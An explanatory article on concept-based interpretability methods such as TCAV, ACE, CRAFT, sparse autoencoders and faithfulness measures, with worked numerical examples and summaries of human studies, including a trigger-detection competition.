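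With 6,000 random examples instead of 60, τ² falls only to 0.151. The remaining noise comes almost entirely from the 60 concept photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau treat those photographs as fixed in their main proofs, so the variance in those proofs measures only the effect of changing the random set. In separate experiments, they found that adding concept examples generally made the CAV more stable as well.

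### What depends on the bell curve

The 1/4 for a neutral concept requires only that positive and negative signs be equally likely, and the 1/20 follows if the five CAVs are also independent. The 0.032, the 1/12 and the means in the table also require the measured sensitivities to follow a normal distribution. Wenkmann and Garreau's proofs support that assumption when there are many random examples, but the normal distribution is only an approximation when a user has a few dozen.

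Schnoor and colleagues also prove that, for a whole class, the matched score has the same expected value as the average over several CAVs and no larger variance, even though all the inputs share one CAV. The proof assumes that the CAVs are normally distributed and that the user knows exactly how much they vary. In practice the user has to estimate this, so the guarantee may not hold exactly.

The calibrated vote also assumes that every value of the true sensitivity was equally likely before the test. A user who expects most concepts to be irrelevant would reject that assumption. The vote's probability is about the direction that the examples define, which may not match the concept's name.

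In the appendix to the α-TCAV paper, Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds. They trained three networks and used them to test ten attributes against ten bird classes. For each combination, they computed 250 CAVs from 40, 160 or 400 examples, and they compared the smooth scores with plain TCAV and an average over five CAVs. The matched score had the lowest variance and plain TCAV the highest. The variance of every score fell as the number of examples grew, though generally more slowly than the variance of the CAVs.

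The smooth scores ranked the concepts in almost the same order as the hard ones did. A user who only wants to know whether "striped" matters more than "dotted" therefore gains little from switching to smooth scores, at least when the concepts are well separated.

To check the votes, Schnoor and colleagues compared them with the signs given by two reference CAVs built from many more photographs. The first pooled all the birds. The second compared birds with and without the attribute inside each species, then averaged over species to avoid picking up differences between them. The calibrated vote agreed best with the pooled reference, while the matched vote generally agreed better with the within-species reference.

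The two references often differed considerably in the share of positive sensitivities. For some smooth scores, the error against the balanced reference rose slightly as the number of examples increased. The extra examples gave a more precise estimate of the pooled direction, but the balanced reference measured a different direction. Averaging and smoothing don't correct that kind of error.

### A score belongs to a layer

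Everything so far concerns a single layer, but users usually want to know about the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs from two layers can mean the same thing. They call two CAVs consistent if, for every input, adding the first to the earlier layer's activation has exactly the same effect on the later layer's activation as adding the second to it directly.

This fails even in a very simple network. Suppose each of two layers outputs one number, the step between them replaces negative numbers with zero, and the earlier CAV is 1. Adding this CAV to an activation of 2 gives 3, so the later activation also rises by 1. Adding it to an activation of −2 gives −1, but the later activation stays at 0, so no single later CAV can equal the change in both cases.

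Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent CAVs can exist only if the function between the layers is linear, or linear plus a pattern that repeats at exactly the step given by the earlier layer's CAV. They consider this unlikely in a real network.

They then measured the mismatch for "striped" in a ResNet-50. Ordinary CAVs matched better than random directions, so the layers share something. But a mismatch remained even when the researchers adjusted the later vector to reduce it. They suggest that CAVs in different layers represent different components of a concept.

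TCAV doesn't need exact consistency, since two scores can agree even if the CAVs behave slightly differently, so comparing the scores is more informative. In a network trained on synthetic shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer, so poor CAV accuracy doesn't explain the contradiction. In the ResNet-50, "striped" raised the logits for "tiger" and "leopard" in the penultimate layer, but the scores in earlier layers showed no sensitivity.

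To find out how common such disagreement is, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score for each concept and class:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the null − 0.5)|

The consistency is 1 if all the layers score on the same side of the null (the mean score of random CAVs) and 0 if they split evenly. If eight of ten layers score above the null and two below, it is 0.6.

| | Synthetic shapes | ResNet-50 |
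|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share of scores equal to 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Share of scores at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |

Most concepts point the same way in most layers. But about one in seven combinations of concept and class in the ResNet-50 had a consistency of 0.5 or less, which means that the concept pointed the opposite way in at least a quarter of the layers. The measure may understate differences between layers, because a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as agreement if the null is 0.5.

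If a concept's influence changes sign between layers, this may sometimes mean that the concept hardly matters. In the bars experiment, the irrelevant colour concept had a positive influence in two layers and a negative one in the third. Averaging over layers would hide the change of sign, since scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs for several layers.

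### What to report beside the score

A user should name the layer next to every score and give the results for the other layers tested, including any results that differ. "Striped scored 0.8 for zebras" is incomplete without this information. If only one layer's results support a conclusion, the conclusion applies only to that layer.

The report should also include the spread of scores across CAVs, the number of CAVs, and the number of examples used for each. Where possible, the user should resample the concept photographs as well as the random ones. The score is also less precise when there are fewer class inputs. With five independently chosen zebra images, a score of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.18 even if the CAV is perfect, compared with about 0.018 for 500 images.

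To measure the size of the effect, the user can start with the median sensitivity, which is 0.30 for the five zebras. This number means little on its own, so it helps to move the activations a stated distance along the CAV and record how much the logits change and how many answers do. A good distance is the typical gap between examples with and without the concept, since a much longer step could produce activations that no real photograph would.

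Finally, the user should plot the individual sensitivities to look for separate clusters, then report a score for each subgroup that matters in use, such as each hospital or age group. For the cats with opposite effects, the scores would be 1.0 for tabbies and 0 for plain cats, instead of a single score of 0.5. Small subgroups need their own error estimates. A score of 0.5 based on 20 photographs has a standard error of about 0.11, so a difference of 0.1 between two such groups could easily be chance.

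## Can people understand the concepts and use the explanation?

A TCAV score is fairly easy to read, although some readers will misread a score of 0.8 for "stripes" as meaning that stripes make up 80% of the evidence. Producing the score is harder because the user has to make several technical choices, despite Kim and colleagues' goal of accessibility.

### The choices a TCAV user still makes

| Choice | What the user needs to know |
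|---|---|
| Concept examples | What the concept looks like, and what else the pictures have in common |
| Negative examples | Which property the CAV should isolate |
| Layer | How layers differ, and that a score can change sign between them |
| Way of computing the CAV | How classifiers and differences of means treat correlated features |
| Significance test | Which reference point, number of retrainings and p-value limit to use |

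A dermatologist can choose pictures of irregular vascular structures better than an engineer can. She could probably choose the negative examples too, once someone explained why they matter. The last three choices require knowledge of machine learning. Software can make them by default, but then the user may never learn that another layer would have reversed the result. Even experts have no settled rule for choosing the layer. In the doctoral thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) asks how to combine the sensitivities of several layers into one for the whole model and leaves the question open.

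Collecting examples is also expensive in medicine, where experts have to label them. Nicolson's TextCAVs lets the user type the concept instead. It uses an image-text model such as CLIP and two linear maps, one from CLIP's features to the network's activations and one back. Training adjusts the maps so that each image's converted features match those the other model computes for it, and so that converting features there and back roughly recovers the originals. When the user types "fork", CLIP turns the word into features, and the first map turns those features into a vector that serves as the CAV.

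TextCAVs uses the network's penultimate layer, where every input has the same gradient, so the user doesn't need photographs of the class either. It ranks the typed phrases by the class's sensitivity to each one. This removes most of the choices in the table, but Nicolson acknowledges that relying on a single layer conflicts with the thesis's advice to test several. The rankings are also noisy. For a chest X-ray network, one of the five top-ranked sentences for "no finding" described a fractured sternal wire.

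A competition tested how much non-experts could learn from the rankings. The organisers trained an image classifier to favour a particular wrong class when a trigger, such as a fork, appeared in the picture. For each of 12 triggers, they showed 100 crowd workers the five phrases whose sensitivity had risen most compared with a clean network, and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. On average, 29% were right, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. For four of the triggers, only 8% were right.

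The competition also included four secret triggers. Nicolson's entry identified all four, using follow-up queries to investigate words that looked out of place. The secret triggers were all everyday objects, which TextCAVs handles better than changes of style, and the people typing the queries had built the method. Although anyone can type a query, choosing the next one may take a good deal of expertise.

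### Letting a program find the concepts

ACE, the unsupervised concept method from Ghorbani and colleagues, explains one class at a time. They ran it on Inception V3 in five steps:

1. Cut 50 pictures of the class into segments, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. ACE does this three times per picture, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that it can capture whole objects, parts and textures. That makes 145 segments per picture and 7,250 in total.
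2. Stretch each segment to the size the network accepts, ignoring its proportions, and record its activation at a late layer.
3. Group segments with similar activations using k-means, which places a chosen number of centres and assigns each segment to the nearest one.
4. Drop the segments that lie far from their centre.
5. Use the remaining segments in each group as concept examples and compute a TCAV score.

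Suppose one centre in the two-number layer from earlier is at (5, 4). A patch of striped hide at (5, 5) is 1 unit away and stays in the group. A patch of sky at (8, 8) is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units away, so ACE drops it even if no other centre is closer. In Ghorbani and colleagues' example of police vans, asphalt appears in almost every picture and forms its own group, but grass that appears in only one picture should drop out.

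ACE's developers still had to choose the layer, and they compromised because earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures while later ones are better at matching objects. ACE also can't find concepts that don't appear within a single segment, such as the distance between two objects.

ICE and CRAFT replace k-means with non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds every activation from the same small set of parts. If the parts are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the activation (5, 4) is 2 × (2, 1) + 1 × (1, 2). Each part becomes a concept, and the amounts, 2 and 1, show how strongly each concept is present. One patch can therefore contain several concepts, whereas k-means assigns each segment to one group. CRAFT can also repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer to split a broad concept into narrower ones.

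A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts each activation into a long list of concept strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. The list can be longer than the activation itself. For an activation h, the strength of one concept is

strength = max(0, v · h + b)

where training sets the vector v and the number b. If v is (0.8, 0.6) and b is −3.9, an activation of (5, 4) gets a strength of 2.5. An activation of (1, 1) would get −2.5, which the formula replaces with 0.

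None of these methods labels its concepts. The user no longer has to supply striped photographs, but has to recognise "striped" from a group of patches, so meaningfulness and coherency are especially important for unsupervised methods.

### Do people recognise the concepts?

Ghorbani and colleagues tested coherency by asking 30 people to find an intruder, the one image out of six that did not belong. Each person answered 15 questions about concepts from ACE and 15 about concepts that people had labelled by hand. They found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for the hand-labelled ones, a difference of about a third of a question per person. Guessing would give 17%. ACE's concepts therefore look coherent, but both scores are too close to 100% for the test to show whether they are better than hand-labelled ones.

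"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" tested whether people find its concepts meaningful. It showed 30 people four image segments from one concept beside four random segments from the same class and asked which set was more meaningful. People chose the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described the set they had chosen in one word. On average, about 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

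The naming result is the weakest of the three and probably the most important for a user. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". All 27 understood the pictures, but when someone turns away from the camera, a network that relies on faces would behave differently from one that relies on people. If the concept gets a high TCAV score, readers who name it differently will draw different conclusions about the network.

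Neither test involves the network's output. People can recognise a group of asphalt patches, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that asphalt wasn't important for predicting "police van". Evidence that the network depends on a concept has to come from other tests, such as their experiment in which they removed the most important concepts from pictures.

People find concepts in text harder to recognise. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, a text classifier with concepts built in. During training, a language model summarises each concept from passages the classifier highlights, and another language model uses the summary to highlight new passages. Training penalises concepts for which the second model's highlights don't match the classifier's.

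Participants in the intruder test saw four highlighted texts, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The averages below cover seven datasets of reviews, news, tweets and scientific citations.

| Method | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 81% | 70% | 90% |
| Cockatiel (matrix factorisation) | 73% | 63% | 85% |
| Concept-Shap | 59% | 43% | 85% |
| ProtoTEx | 57% | 35% | 75% |

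ECO-Concept came first on every dataset, sometimes narrowly. Three people judged each of a method's 20 concepts per dataset, and on the tweets ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by one answer out of 60. A language model judged that only 60–85% of ECO-Concept's concepts had a clear meaning, depending on the dataset, so users of even the best method would still see several unclear concepts.

Language models can also suggest names for concepts. When Sun and colleagues showed people these summaries alongside example texts, their average agreement was between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5. This test is easier to pass than ACE's, because people may accept a reasonable summary even if they would have chosen different words.

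### Measuring readability without people

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of concepts, too many for people to check. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cheap way to check concepts from language models automatically. A program finds the words that activate a concept most strongly, along with the context words that matter most to those activations. It converts each word to a vector representing its meaning, then averages the cosine similarities between pairs of words. For example, if three words have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is 0.8.

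One sparse-autoencoder concept in the study responded to "north", "west", "east" and "south", so a reader can name it immediately. Another is harder to name because it responded to "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician".

Li and colleagues also measure readability on the output side, using the words that the model becomes most likely to produce when the concept is highly active. A concept can be readable on one side but not the other, and the measures for the two sides had correlations below 0.15.

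Li and colleagues checked the measures by having three people rate concepts from a small language model on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of concept pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

| Comparison | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another (average) | 0.77 | 0.75 |
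| Word similarity with people | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Language-model score with people | 0.54 | 0.09 |

With no ties, a τ of 0.77 means two rankings agree on the order of about 88% of pairs, and a τ of 0.56 means they agree on 78%. Word similarity therefore agrees with people less than people agree with each other. It is good enough to filter out the worst of several thousand concepts, but not to decide between two similar ones.

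The language-model score comes from a model that summarises a concept and then predicts its activations from the summary. On the input side, it did about as well as word similarity, and slightly better by another measure of correlation (0.70 against 0.68). But it cost around a dollar per concept, and its results varied too much between runs to meet the usual standard for test reliability.

Li and colleagues also compared readability with several measures of faithfulness, based on how much altering a concept in the activations changes the model's output. The correlations ranged from 0 to 0.30, so choosing the most readable concepts is a poor way to find the ones the model relies on.

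### How many concepts can people handle?

Even clear concepts become hard to use in large numbers. Ramaswamy and colleagues reviewed explanations that used between 112 and 1,197 concepts. To find out how many concepts are practical, they recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

Each participant looked at ten pictures of scenes and ticked the concepts they could see. The explanation gave each concept a weight for each of four scene types, and the interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts. Suppose "bathroom" gets 2 for a toilet and 1 for a mirror, while "bedroom" gets 2 for a bed and 1.5 for a mirror. A picture with a toilet and a mirror scores 3 for "bathroom" and 1.5 for "bedroom". If a participant misses the toilet, the scores become 1 and 1.5, and the answer changes to "bedroom".

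A separate group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures that the network had assigned to each scene.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Median time per picture | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

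Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which ticking the right concepts would lead to the network's answer. The first three groups would have scored 100% if they had ticked every concept correctly, so missed or wrongly ticked concepts account for the whole shortfall of about 36 points. The concepts' advantage over example pictures may be due to chance, since the 4.8-point difference between 8 concepts and the examples has a standard error of about 7 points with about 31 people in each group.

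Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the network's predictions each one explained correctly. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit on the number of concepts.

The evidence for that number is weak. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, prediction hardly changed, and nobody tried the task with 64. It is safer to conclude that each added concept takes the reader more time and, in this study, didn't measurably improve prediction. The explanations tested were weighted sums, in which one missed concept can change the answer. Readers don't have to add up a list of TCAV scores, so they may cope with a longer one, but Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't test this.

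### Do explanations help people predict the model?

A person can recognise every concept in an explanation and still be unable to predict the model's outputs. Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps someone make these predictions, and researchers measure it as the share of predictions that match the model's actual outputs.

Sun and colleagues ran such a test with 24 people, using 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Without an explanation, people correctly predicted the classifier's output 80.8% of the time for the reviews and 70.8% for the news. With ECO-Concept's explanations, accuracy rose to 98.3% and 86.7%. Cockatiel's explanations did nearly as well, at 96.7% and 83.3%.

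These gains are weak evidence of understanding, because participants saw the explanation of the same output they had to predict. The explanation showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so participants could read off the answer. They would have scored 100% with a label that said "the model chose sports", which explains nothing. Sun and colleagues also report that ECO-Concept increased people's trust, but for the beer reviews average confidence fell slightly, from 4.52 without an explanation to 4.45 with one.

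A stricter test withholds the explanation when people make their predictions. Colin and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test, but using it to compare many methods is expensive. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the people with language models. The language model, called the simulator, first reads a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then sees example texts with the classifier's outputs and the concepts behind each one. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without explanations. If it matches the classifier on 14 of 20 texts, the score is 0.70.

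The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, method and other settings, and cost about $7. Poché and colleagues ranked the methods by how often each beat the others under the same settings, and non-negative matrix factorisation came first overall. Singular value decomposition, a related technique that allows negative numbers, did well on several standard measures of concept quality but gave less useful explanations. The researchers present the language models as an approximation that can motivate studies with people but not replace them.

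*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same first author, casts doubt on what the scores measure. It broadly reproduced the ranking but found that explanations changed the simulators' predictions only slightly. On several datasets, a simulator given only the task and the class names already scored above 0.7.

The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. It can do this without learning anything about the classifier if the same texts are hard for both.

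For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against that class. Both methods scored 0.712, but the simulator could presumably recognise a dentist's biography without either explanation.

To try to prevent this, ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so the simulator had to work out what each label meant. The follow-up shows that hiding the names rewards explanations for revealing them. An "explanation" that linked Class 0 to the concept "surgeon" outscored every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

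Explanations helped more when the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend difficult or unfamiliar tasks, more examples of the classifier's errors, and a control explanation that only names the class. The four simulators in the follow-up were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, and explanations didn't help one of them. Larger models might benefit more.

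Studies with people need the same precautions. In Sun and colleagues' study, participants matched the classifier on 71–81% of texts before seeing any explanation, because they could read the texts and judge them for themselves.

### Ten clinicians and a model more accurate than they were

People who use a model at work usually want to make better decisions, not to predict its output. In a study reported in Nicolson's thesis, ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They had to judge by eye, although they normally measure the head. At least a day later, they repeated the task with the model's estimate beside each image. After at least one more day, they repeated it with both the estimates and explanations.

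The explanations used prototypes instead of CAVs. They highlighted regions of the ultrasound image and showed similar regions from training images of a known age. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about concept-based explanations.

| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Clinicians with the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
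| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The estimate accounted for most of the improvement, and the further gain of 1.4 days with explanations was not statistically significant. Clinicians would have done better still by copying the model. An explanation can improve on copying only if it helps people recognise when the model is wrong.

Nicolson measured how far clinicians moved toward the model's estimate using the weight of advice, which is (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate). A clinician who first estimates 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 26 and settles on 28 has a weight of 2 / 4 = 0.5. The average rose from 0.64 with the model's estimate alone to 0.70 with explanations, but the clinicians reported trusting the model less. Nicolson suggests that the highlighted regions didn't match how clinicians judge age by eye. One participant found the explanations confusing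 because the highlighted regions often seemed unrelated to the image, and another lost interest in the model's estimates.

Nicolson also counted how often their reliance was justified, meaning they moved towards the model when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and otherwise did not. Justified reliance rose only from 66% to 69% of cases. The most common mistake was ignoring the model when it was right, which happened in 20% of cases even with explanations.

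Six of the ten clinicians became more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Some of the gain may come from practice, since every clinician saw the explanations in the last round. A larger study could separate the effect of practice from that of the explanations by giving half the clinicians only the estimate in the last round.

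## Does the explanation reflect what the model computes?

A concept may be easy to recognise but have little effect on the network's output. *FACE* compares the top concepts that three methods found in a network that identifies grey hair in portraits. CRAFT's showed the hair, ICE's showed the forehead and FACE's showed the facial features. These can't all be the concept that most affects the network's output.

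Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. There is no independent record of the concepts a network uses, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They remove concepts and see how the prediction changes, check whether the concepts contain enough information to recover the prediction, or calculate an output from the explanation alone and compare it with the network's.

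### Taking concepts away and putting them back

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE with two measures adapted from research on pixel importance. The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set of concepts that lets the network predict the class. The smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

One test used 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. Researchers cut them into segments and matched each segment to the most similar concept. They then added or removed concepts, starting with the highest TCAV score. With the top five concepts present, the network regained about 80% of its original accuracy. With those five removed, it misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. Removing any five large patches could reduce accuracy somewhat, so the researchers also added and removed concepts in random and reverse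 order for comparison.

In another test, they pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The network could recognize "zebra" from patches of zebra skin, without legs or a head in the right place.

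*FACE* turns adding and removing into scores between 0 and 1. Its deletion score removes concepts from the activation in order of importance and measures the area above the accuracy curve. The area is large if accuracy drops early. Suppose two explanations rank the same four concepts differently:

| Concepts removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.675 |
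| Second ranking | 100% | 90% | 70% | 40% | 0% | 0.375 |

The first ranking scores higher because removing its top concept halves the network's accuracy. The insertion score is higher when accuracy recovers quickly as the concepts are added back to a blank activation.

Like ICE and CRAFT, the FACE method uses non-negative matrix factorisation, but it also penalises parts that change the network's predictions, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is 0 when they are identical. It minimises

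½ × (squared reconstruction error) + λ × (KL divergence)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The results below are for a ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class.

| Method | Insertion score | Deletion score | Reconstruction error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.497 | 0.220 |

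FACE rebuilds the activations least accurately but preserves the predictions best. This is possible because some errors in an activation affect the predictions more than others. If a logit is 10 times the first number in a layer and does not depend on the second, an error of 0.1 in the first number changes the logit by 1, while an error of 5 in the second does not change it.

Kůr and colleagues prove that the average error in the output is at most L times the average error in the activation, where L is the most the output can change per unit of change in the activation. In the example, L is 10, so the bound allows an output error of 50 for the activation error of 5, even though that error is harmless. Good reconstruction therefore guarantees good predictions only when the reconstruction error is very small or L is low.

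FACE's advantage on insertion and deletion is partly built in, because both scores depend on rebuilt activations and FACE is trained to preserve the model's predictions when its concepts rebuild the activation. Its theoretical guarantee is also fairly weak. The differences between the probabilities predicted from the original and rebuilt activations add up to at most √(2 × KL divergence), which is 0.66 for a divergence of 0.220. The probability of "zebra" could fall from 84% to 51% within that limit.

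### What counts as removing a concept

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests because it is unclear how to remove one concept without disturbing the others, and because the altered input may be unlike anything the network was trained on.

The earlier matrix factorisation example illustrates both problems. The activation (5, 4) was 2 × (2, 1) plus 1 × (1, 2). If the two parts are "striped" and "hooves", and the zebra logit is the activation's first number plus half its second, the logit is 7. One way to delete "striped" is to set its amount to 0. This leaves (1, 2) and a logit of 2, so stripes appear to contribute 5.

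Another way is to remove everything in the activation that points in the "striped" direction. This leaves (−0.6, 1.2) and a logit of 0, so stripes appear to contribute 7. But the deletion also removes some of the "hooves" part, because the two directions overlap. And if the layer replaces negative numbers with zero, no photograph could produce an activation of −0.6.

Deletion in photographs raises the same questions. ACE's test paints the segments grey, but a zebra with a grey patch isn't the same as a zebra without stripes, and the network might respond to the patch as if it were elephant skin. The tests for MCD fill the gap with generated image content, and those for HU-MCD try to keep the masked region from affecting the network's output. Averaging over everything that could plausibly replace the concept would be more accurate but would take a lot of computation.

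A dishonest developer can also exploit unrealistic inputs. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour only on such inputs, so that the explanation did not show the model's dependence on undesirable features. A similar change could make a deletion test give misleading results.

These are good reasons not to rely on deletion alone, but the second objection depends on where the deletion happens. Kumar and Ahuja worry about unrealistic inputs because a highly non-linear model can respond to them unpredictably. If only a linear layer remains after the deletion, as in FACE's tests, that layer computes the logits from (−0.6, 1.2) by the same rule as from any other activation. Painted photographs pass through the whole network, so the objection fully applies to them.

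### Are the concepts enough?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid deletion. They ask how accurately the network could classify if it received only the concept scores. A score is the dot product of a concept vector with the activation for one part of the input, with small values set to zero. A small trained network converts the scores back into an activation, and the original network's remaining layers turn that into a prediction. The completeness of a set of concepts is

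η = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

where the accuracy from concept scores is the best that any conversion can achieve. If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing 50% and the concept scores 70%, completeness is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5.

One network classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts found in it had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to about 88.8% accuracy from the concept scores if guessing is right half the time.

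Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts. In one of the paper's examples, every concept is present or absent with equal probability, and the output is 1 if an odd number are present. Someone who knows all the concepts except one can only guess the output, so the completeness without the missing concept is 0. Adding it raises the completeness to 1. TCAV could miss these concepts because each has opposite effects on different inputs, like stripes for the tabbies and plain cats, so its TCAV score would be close to 0.5.

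High completeness is weak evidence of faithfulness because the formula compares the concept-based predictions with the true labels, not with the network's predictions. Suppose the network misclassifies 10 of 100 reviews, and the predictions made from the concept scores are wrong on 10 different reviews. Completeness is 1, even though the two sets of predictions disagree on 20 reviews.

Random directions can also be complete, for the same reason that post-hoc bottlenecks built from them can predict well. The exception is when setting small scores to zero discards too much information. Yeh and colleagues point out that a complete set of concepts may make no sense to people, which could mean that the network relies on something hard to explain. It could also just mean that the method found an unhelpful way to encode the activation.

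### Dividing the credit between concepts

To measure one concept's importance, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Their score, ConceptSHAP, is the average increase in completeness when a concept joins the set, taken over every order in which the concepts could join. For m concepts, the share of concept i is

s(i) = Σ [|S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

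The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. Suppose "striped" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "hooves" alone 0.4 and both together 0.9.

| Order | Added by "striped" | Added by "hooves" |
|---|---|---|
| "Striped" first | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "Hooves" first | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average (ConceptSHAP) | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The shares add up to the total of 0.9. Two concepts that always add the same amount get equal shares, and a concept that never adds anything gets 0. If you average the completeness over several classes, each concept's share is the average of its shares for the individual classes. Only the Shapley value has all four properties.

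A fair division of completeness can still mislead, because each concept's share depends on which other concepts are in the list. If a program adds "banded", which exactly duplicates "striped", the two split the credit. Each gets 0.28, so "hooves", with 0.33, becomes the most important concept even though the network hasn't changed. In an experiment with animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues cut 70 concepts to 53 by removing near-duplicates before computing the shares. Even 53 concepts can form about nine quadrillion different sets, so users have to estimate the shares from a sample of those sets.

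The film reviews allow a comparison with a different measure of importance. Yeh and colleagues added five phrases typical of a concept to the end of every test review and recorded the network's average score, which was 0.516 before the additions. A higher score means a more positive review.

| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding phrases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct criticism ("worst", "awful") | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
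| 2. Milder negative wording ("not", "too") | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3. Remarks about the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4. Strong praise ("excellent", "perfect") | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

Direct criticism moved the score far more than mild negative wording, yet it has the smaller share. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that direct criticism can't account for. If so, the results differ because the shares measure how much each concept helps to sort a collection of reviews, while the added phrases show how much the network's score changes when a concept appears.

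The published shares add up to 0.90, although they should add up to the completeness of 0.97. Small differences between shares, such as that between 0.280 and 0.306, therefore deserve little weight.

### Calculating the output from the explanation

Completeness tests the concepts with the help of a trained network that the reader of the explanation never sees. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a measure of faithfulness should use only what the reader gets. Their measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), follows from three requirements for the surrogate and its scoring:

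- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning a person would do to get from the explanation to the output.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance of each concept.
- The scoring should count errors on all classes, not just the correct or predicted one.

SURF's surrogate multiplies each concept's score by its importance for a class and adds the results:

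surrogate logit for class i = Σ (importance of concept k for class i) × (score of concept k)

In the zebra photograph from the start, the network's logits were 6 for zebra, 4 for horse and 3 for okapi. Suppose an explanation gives these numbers:

| Class | Score × importance | Surrogate logit | Network's logit | Surrogate probability | Network's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 67% | 84% |
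| Horse | 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 | 4 | 4 | 24% | 11% |
| Okapi | 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 | 3 | 3 | 9% | 4% |

The logit error is the average difference between the logits, (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. The probability error is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities, about 0.18. This is the share of probability that the surrogate gives to the wrong classes, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Kumar and Ahuja report both the probability error and the logit error because either can be small when the surrogate's logits are wrong. If every surrogate logit were 10 too high, the probability error would be 0 and the logit error 10. But the logit error, when averaged over 100 logits, can be small even if the logit of the predicted class is badly wrong.

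### What the randomisation check catches

ICE measures faithfulness by rebuilding the activation from the concepts and passing it through the network's last layer. When Kumar and Ahuja randomised a perfect explanation in stages, random importances still got a perfect score on this measure. The table compares this measure with SURF on the same network, a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes.

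| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's measure: probability error | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| SURF: probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
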